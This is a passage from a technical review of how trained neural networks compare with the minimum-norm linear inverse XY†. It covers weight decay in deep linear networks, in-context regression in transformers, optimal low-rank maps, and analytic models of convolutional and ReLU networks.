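Ziyin, Li and Meng, in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022), analysed this minimum for networks with one output and found that common initializations can place the weights where training leads to it. The theorem of Laus and colleagues rules out such a collapse up to step T because it assumes wide layers and large enough initial weights. Starting with very small weights, as an alternative to weight decay, leaves a small off-subspace component, but the network then learns slowly at first, and even a little weight decay can trap it at this minimum and stop it from learning at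 all.

### The experiments

Laus and colleagues first compared training with and without weight decay for d = 200, m = 100 and s = 5. They trained a five-layer network of width 400 for 100,000 steps with a step size of 0.001. Without weight decay, the result was not very robust to Gaussian noise in the measurements. Weight decay improved robustness considerably, in line with the theorem.

Three further experiments tracked the relative training error and the operator norm of the off-subspace component. Each used 1,000 training pairs, signals equally strong in every direction of the subspace, and a step size of 0.1.

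| Varied | Dimensions | Network | λ | Training error | Off-subspace component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, from 2 to 32 | d = 256, m = 128 | width 512 | 10⁻³ | almost the same for all s | same rate of decay, with a constant offset |
| depth | d = 64, m = 32, s = 4 | width 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | similar for all depths, about 20λ at the end | smaller for deeper networks |
| λ | d = 64, m = 32, s = 4 | width 1,000, depth 3 | varied | about 10λ | faster decay for larger λ |

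The first experiment agrees with the theorem, in which s has no direct effect on the rate of convergence. It also suggests that the theorem requires more width than necessary. For s = 32, d·sr(X) is 8,192 before including the constants and the polynomial in L, but a width of 512 was enough.

The theorem does not establish the advantage of depth. That advantage probably arises because weight decay shrinks the random initial part of every layer's weights. The off-subspace component is a product of these parts, so with L layers it can initially fall like (1 − ηλ)^(Lt) instead of (1 − ηλ)^t. The part of each layer that fits the data does not shrink in the same way, because the data gradient keeps restoring it. If this explanation is right, the advantage depends on using similar step sizes in all layers, a case the proof does not cover.

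In the last experiment, a larger λ removed the unwanted component faster but left a larger training error. For signals of this strength, the calculation behind the earlier table gives a relative error of only about λ at the global minimum, but the networks levelled off at ten or twenty times that value. Laus and colleagues do not explain the difference.

For a linear network, multiplying the trained map by YY† once avoids the trade-off, because it removes the off-subspace component without changing the fit. One could also compute XY† directly. The theorem is therefore of little use for solving linear problems. It is interesting because ordinary training, with no information about the subspace, finds a map close to XY†.

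### Earlier convergence results and low rank

Most earlier proofs concern training without weight decay. According to Laus and colleagues, Du and Hu showed in 2019 that gradient descent from Gaussian weights reaches zero training error at a linear rate if the width grows in proportion to the input dimension and the depth. The first phase of the new proof builds on that work. Hu, Xiao and Pennington removed the dependence on depth by starting from orthogonal matrices. Arora and colleagues required approximately balanced initial weights and a condition that excludes certain solutions whose rank is too low. Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2024) dropped that condition in *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks*, which extended an analysis of gradient flow (the limit of very small steps) to gradient descent.

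These results show that training can fit the data, but not which interpolant it finds. By the first-layer argument, a network that converges without weight decay keeps the random off-subspace component it started with. Proving that it converges faster, or under weaker assumptions, therefore would not show that it ends any closer to XY†.

Two studies with weight decay found the same time scale as the theorem. Laus and colleagues report that Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari observed the best performance after about 1/(ηλ) steps. Wang and Jacot studied stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random part of the training data. They proved that with small weight decay it first converges to a map whose rank is too high, and then has a positive probability of finding a low-rank one after a number of passes through the data proportional to 1/(ηλ). Their theorem does not establish whether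 the low-rank map fits the data well.

A good fit of low rank need not be XY†. Every interpolant of signals that span an s-dimensional subspace has rank at least s, and infinitely many interpolants besides XY† have rank exactly s. For example, the three interpolants of the pair (3, 4) and (1, 2, 2) compared earlier all have rank one but differ in noise gain. The bound on the off-subspace component is therefore essential to the result of Laus and colleagues, along with the fit and the rank.

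### Signals near a subspace

The theorem becomes weak if X has small nonzero singular values. For a fixed γ, the training time grows with κ². Suppose real signals vary mainly within a subspace but also vary faintly in one direction outside it, with 1/10,000 of the energy of the strongest direction. Then κ = 100, and the guarantee requires 10,000 times as many steps as for κ = 1. The decay strength λ must also be 10,000 times smaller relative to the strongest signals, because the theorem requires the network to fit the faint direction too.

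In practice, one might not want the network to reach the minimum-norm interpolant, because fitting faint signals exactly also amplifies noise. Laus and colleagues consider it plausible that gradient descent with weight decay would quickly learn the strong part of such data, but they leave the analysis to future work. The table of signal strengths supports this for the global minimum, where a network with two or three layers ignores a direction whose strength is half of λ. Such a network would differ from XY† in the faint directions, which could make it more accurate under test noise.

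### Noisy training measurements

The proof also relies on noiseless training measurements, because they leave m − s directions in which the data gradient is exactly zero. With noise of variance σ² in the columns of Y and more training pairs than measurements, the training measurements normally span all m directions, so the map no longer has a separate off-subspace component.

This has some benefit for a network with random initial weights. Suppose gradient descent trains a single matrix on n noisy pairs, with n much larger than m. In a direction that contains only noise, the data multiply the weights by 1 − ηnσ² on average at each step. The noise therefore acts like weight decay of strength nσ², and it removes the initial weights faster than the explicit penalty does if nσ² is larger than λ.

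But gradient descent then approaches the least-squares fit to noisy measurements, which has the higher noise gain that Kausik and colleagues calculated. For m = 100, s = 5 and strong signals, the noise gain is about 5.9 with 1,000 training pairs, compared with 58 with 110 pairs. With only 110 pairs, a network trained with early stopping or stronger weight decay could be much more robust than one that reached XY†.

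## 2022 to 2026: other standards of comparison for trained networks

If the training measurements are noisy, or if the signals have structure that no single matrix can exploit, a network may differ from XY† because it is more accurate. Judging such a network requires a standard other than its distance from XY†.

### Transformers that solve a regression problem in the prompt

Transformers are the type of network behind large language models. These models can do in-context learning, which means they pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch to do this for linear regression. Each prompt has its own row w of 20 hidden weights. The prompt contains n examples, each a vector y of 20 random numbers with its value wy, followed by a new vector whose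 value the network has to predict.

In the notation used here, the examples form a 20-by-n matrix Y and a row x = wY. With fewer than 20 examples, this linear system for w is underdetermined, and Garg and colleagues compared the network with the minimum-norm solution xY†, which is XY† for a signal with a single entry. A reconstruction network can store one inverse map in its weights, but the transformer receives a new Y in every prompt, so it has to do the equivalent of computing a pseudoinverse each time. Since w has no preferred direction and the values contain no noise, no estimator has a smaller expected squared error than xY†.

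On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, the error of xY† is 1 − n/20 for up to 20 examples and zero for larger n. The transformer's error was comparable for every n, at 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Memorization can't explain this, because even the best of the 32 million different rows w used in training, chosen separately for each prompt, would give an error of about 0.2.

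Two estimators can have similar errors and still be different functions, so Garg and colleagues also examined how the network's prediction changes with the new vector. The prediction's gradient pointed almost exactly along xY†. For new vectors perpendicular to all those in the prompt, where xY† gives zero, the network's error was close to 1, so its output must also have been close to zero, meaning it had almost no off-subspace component.

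The agreement was weaker for prompts unlike those in training. In every row of this table, xY† has an error of zero.

| Test prompts with 40 examples | Transformer's error |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.0006 |
| Vectors from a 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0006 |
| New vector with a different pattern of signs from the examples | 0.004 |
| Row w three times as large | 0.028 |
| Vectors a third as large | 0.30 |
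| Vectors three times as large | 0.58 |

The network therefore approximates xY† only for vectors of roughly the size it was trained on.

A trained network can also have lower error than the minimum-norm solution. When only three of the 20 entries of w were nonzero, a transformer trained on such prompts had errors of 0.58 with five examples and 0.09 with ten, while the minimum-norm solution has expected errors of 0.75 and 0.5. The Lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, is a better standard here, and its errors were 0.62 and 0.08.

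### Noisy prompts and the number of training tasks

Garg and colleagues then added noise of variance 1 to the values in the test prompts. The transformer, which had trained without noise, kept following xY† except near 20 examples, and its error showed the same double descent. Matching the minimum-norm solution is a weakness here, because ridge regression would have a lower error. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives the exact standard of comparison, which is ridge regression with penalty σ². This has the smallest mean squared error if the entries of w are independent standard normal variables and the noise has variance σ². With 20 examples and σ² = 1, the formula of Hastie and colleagues gives ridge regression an error of about 0.2, while the expected error of xY† is infinite.

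Ridge regression is the right standard only if every prompt has a new w. If the training prompts all take w from the same set of M rows, the best prediction uses an average of those rows, weighted by how well each explains the examples. For small M, this memorizing estimator is much more accurate than ridge regression on the training tasks, but it fails on new ones.

According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), Raventós and colleagues found that transformers behave like the memorizing estimator below a critical number of training tasks and approach ridge regression above it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift in several kinds of task. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) tested 17 values of M, the number of training tasks, from 1 to 65,536. At M = 32, the network first approached the general solution and later specialized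 in its training tasks, so the result of a comparison can depend on when training stops.

The choice of tasks also affects the speed of training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that a simplified one-layer transformer converges faster in training when the rows w come from two overlapping subspaces than when they come from the single larger subspace that contains both.

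Other work from 2026 examines which calculation a transformer performs. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a simplified transformer that computes the least-squares prediction for a line with an unknown slope and intercept. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) presents experiments as evidence that a trained network uses a construction of this kind. The network was trained to output the least-squares prediction, so its agreement with least squares is expected, and only the evidence about its internal calculation is informative.

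As with XY†, fitting noise exactly is not always harmful. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) flipped 40% of the labels in the prompts of a classification task. The network reproduced the wrong labels and still classified new, clean inputs correctly.

### The best linear map of limited rank

Many networks have an encoder, which compresses the measurements to r numbers, and a decoder, which turns these numbers into a signal. If both are linear, the inverse map has rank at most r. Comparing such a network with XY† is unfair if r is smaller than the rank of XY†. DeLise, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Linear Baseline Models for Scientific Machine Learning*, derived the best map of limited rank. Write E[yyᵀ] = LLᵀ, and let (·)_r keep the r largest singular values of a matrix and set the others to zero. The map

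W_r = (E[xyᵀ](L†)ᵀ)_r L†

has the smallest mean squared error of all maps with rank at most r and, if several tie, the smallest Frobenius norm among them. Replacing the expectations with averages over the training pairs gives

W_r = (XY†Y)_r Y†.

Without a rank limit, the first formula is the Wiener filter and the second is XY†. DeLise and colleagues point out that the second formula does not use any knowledge of the forward matrix, so it may not be the best way to estimate the ideal map.

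A rank limit protects against test noise only if the formula takes that noise into account. Let A be diagonal with entries 1, 0.1 and 0.01, as in an earlier example, and let the signal's coordinates be uncorrelated with variances 1, 1.1 and 1.2. For noiseless measurements, the best rank-2 map keeps the second and third coordinates, because they vary most, and multiplies the third measurement by 100. With noise of variance 0.001, the best rank-2 map keeps the first and second coordinates instead, because the third measurement is mostly noise.

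DeLise and colleagues first compared the formula with trained networks on medical images of 28 by 28 pixels, to which they added blur and noise. The images came from four collections of about 1,000 to more than 200,000 images each. At ranks from 25 to 775, the formula always gave a smaller error than a trained linear encoder and decoder. The difference was largest at low ranks, according to their blog post *Model Aware and Data Driven Inference*. Since the trained network could represent the same map and minimized the same average error, the gap measures how incomplete its training was.

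Two further tests included nonlinear networks.

| Test | Error measure | Formula | Trained linear network | Trained nonlinear network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns of 194 stocks | mean squared error × 10⁴ | 2.88 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Water, familiar kinds of initial state | relative error | 0.18 | not tested | 0.26 |
| Water, new kinds of initial state | relative error | 0.12 | not tested | 0.87 |

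For the stocks, the task was to compress each day's returns to three numbers and then restore them. DeLise and colleagues attribute the nonlinear network's larger error to overfitting. But the linear network's error was almost as large, which suggests that the training procedure caused both.

In the shallow-water test, the task was to recover the initial state of a simulated layer of water from its noisy state 1,500 time steps later. The equations are nonlinear, but the simulation treats some of them as linear, which may have helped the linear map. DeLise and colleagues concede that another nonlinear network might outperform the linear map, but the test does show that this network failed to learn something a single matrix could.

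In the water test, however, DeLise and colleagues limited the matrix's rank to 250 and added a small ridge penalty, so it was not XY†. Both changes probably helped, because m/n was 1.23 (12,288 measurements per state and 10,000 training pairs), close to the peak where XY† amplifies noise most.

### Convolutional networks as constrained estimators

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, with nonlinear steps in between. In *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) looked for a formula that predicts the output of these networks. They started with the estimator that has the smallest mean squared error if every signal is one of the training images. This estimator averages the training images, weighting each by how well it explains the measurements.

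As the noise goes to zero, the estimator returns the training image whose measurements are closest to the new ones, so networks that generalize must be computing something else. In the three-coordinate example, A keeps the first two coordinates. If the training signals are (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) and the new measurements are (3, 3), this estimator returns (2, 2, 2), while XY† returns the correct signal, (3, 3, 3).

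Nguyen and colleagues therefore added two constraints that apply to convolutional networks with small filters. Each output pixel may depend only on a small patch of the input around it, and the rule must be the same at every position. The best estimator under these constraints also has an explicit formula. If the network receives one measurement per pixel, each output pixel is a weighted average of all the pixels in all the training images. A training pixel's weight is proportional to

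exp(−‖p − q‖²/(2σ²)),

where p is the patch of new measurements around the output pixel and q is the patch around the training pixel in the noiseless measurements of its image. The result is a patchwork of pieces from many training images, so it can differ from all of them.

They compared this formula with three types of network, which they had modified to satisfy both constraints exactly. The tasks were removing noise, removing blur and filling in a missing square. The networks' outputs generally agreed with the formula to 25 decibels or better, a typical difference of at most about 6% of the full brightness range. For knee images from fastMRI with four-fold acceleration, the difference was about 2.3% on training images and between 3.0% and 3.7% on test images.

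The formula predicted the networks least well for test images with little noise. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the measurements of these images often lie far from those of any training image. When they averaged the formula over small random changes to the measurements, it came 1 to 3 decibels closer to the networks' outputs and about 1 decibel closer to the true images. The original formula is therefore not an upper limit on accuracy for new images, and a network that departs from it may be more accurate. The formula is more useful for predicting a network's output than for judging its accuracy.

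### ReLU networks with a linear target

The correct answer for a nonlinear network can still be a linear map. The ReLU function, a common nonlinear step, replaces negative numbers with zero. Two ReLU units are enough to represent any row a of an inverse map, because

ay = ReLU(ay) − ReLU(−ay).

Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, proved that gradient descent on both layers of such a network finds the row a. They assume that the values are noiseless, the measurements are Gaussian, and the number of training pairs n is at least a constant times m. The initial weights must be fairly small, and the two output weights must have opposite signs. After an initial phase, the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

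With this many Gaussian measurement vectors, the only row that fits the training pairs is the corresponding row of XY†. The theorem shows that a ReLU network can find a linear map, but not whether it would find the minimum-norm one if several fit the training pairs.

Training can also fail because, with unlimited data, the gradient vanishes at infinitely many points where the network computes only ReLU(ay) or only −ReLU(−ay). The output is then correct for half of the measurements and zero for the rest, so the mean squared error is half the variance of the target. In experiments with two units, Tinaz and colleagues found that training got stuck only when both output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. With more units, the output weights are less likely to all start with the same sign, and training usually succeeded.

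### Signals from three subspaces

Laus and colleagues also ran an experiment that their theorem for deep linear networks does not cover. The signals had d = 200 entries and came from three subspaces of dimension 5, with m = 100 measurements. The network had five layers, with a ReLU before the last layer. As in their linear experiment, a network trained without weight decay was sensitive to measurement noise, and weight decay made it considerably more robust.

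XY† is one standard of comparison for such a network. Three random subspaces of dimension 5 together span 15 dimensions, and a random forward matrix with 100 measurements is one-to-one on that span, so the earlier results for a single subspace apply with s = 15. If the clean training pairs fill the span, XY† still recovers every noiseless signal exactly, and its noise gain is close to 15, so its typical error is near σ√15, or 3.9σ. No linear map that is exact on the three subspaces can do better, because it must also be exact on their span. If the subspace containing the signal is known, an estimator can use a basis with only five columns, which reduces the error to about σ√5, or 2.2σ. For a Gaussian forward matrix of this size, the two errors are closer to 4.2σ and 2.3σ.

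A nonlinear estimator can often find the right subspace itself. Each subspace of signals produces a five-dimensional subspace of noiseless measurements, and the estimator can choose the one closest to the new measurements. Random subspaces of this size are nearly perpendicular, so by a rough calculation the choice is rarely wrong even if the noise vector is as long as the noiseless measurement vector. A network with a typical error of 3σ would therefore be more accurate than XY† but could still be improved.

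With more subspaces, XY† also stops being exact. For example, 25 random subspaces of dimension 5 span 125 dimensions, and no matrix can recover all of those from 100 measurements. A nonlinear estimator could still tell the subspaces apart, because any two of them span only 10 dimensions.

### What each standard requires

The following table also includes the Wiener filter and total-variation minimization, which earlier comparisons used.

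| Standard | What it requires | Noise it suits | What a gap between it and a network means |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY† | clean training pairs | weak, uncorrelated test noise of equal variance | for a linear network that fits the pairs, an off-subspace component; a more accurate network shrinks its output or uses nonlinear structure |
| Wiener filter or ridge regression | signal covariance and noise level | random noise of any known strength | a less accurate network shrinks by the wrong amount or has not finished learning; a more accurate one uses nonlinear structure |
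| Memorizing estimator | all the training tasks and the noise level | random noise in the prompt's values | on new tasks, a more accurate network has learned a general method |
| Best map of rank r | covariances or training pairs, and r | whatever noise the covariances include | for a linear network of the same rank, unfinished training |
| Total-variation minimization | forward matrix, a bound on the noise, and signals with few jumps | bounded noise, including the worst case | a larger worst-case error shows avoidable instability |
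| Local estimator for convolutional networks | training images, forward matrix, noise level and patch size | Gaussian noise of known variance | the network is smoother than the formula or uses a wider area of the image; either one may be more accurate |
| Estimator told the subspace | forward matrix and the subspace of each signal | weak, uncorrelated test noise of equal variance | the network does not fully exploit the subspace that contains the signal |
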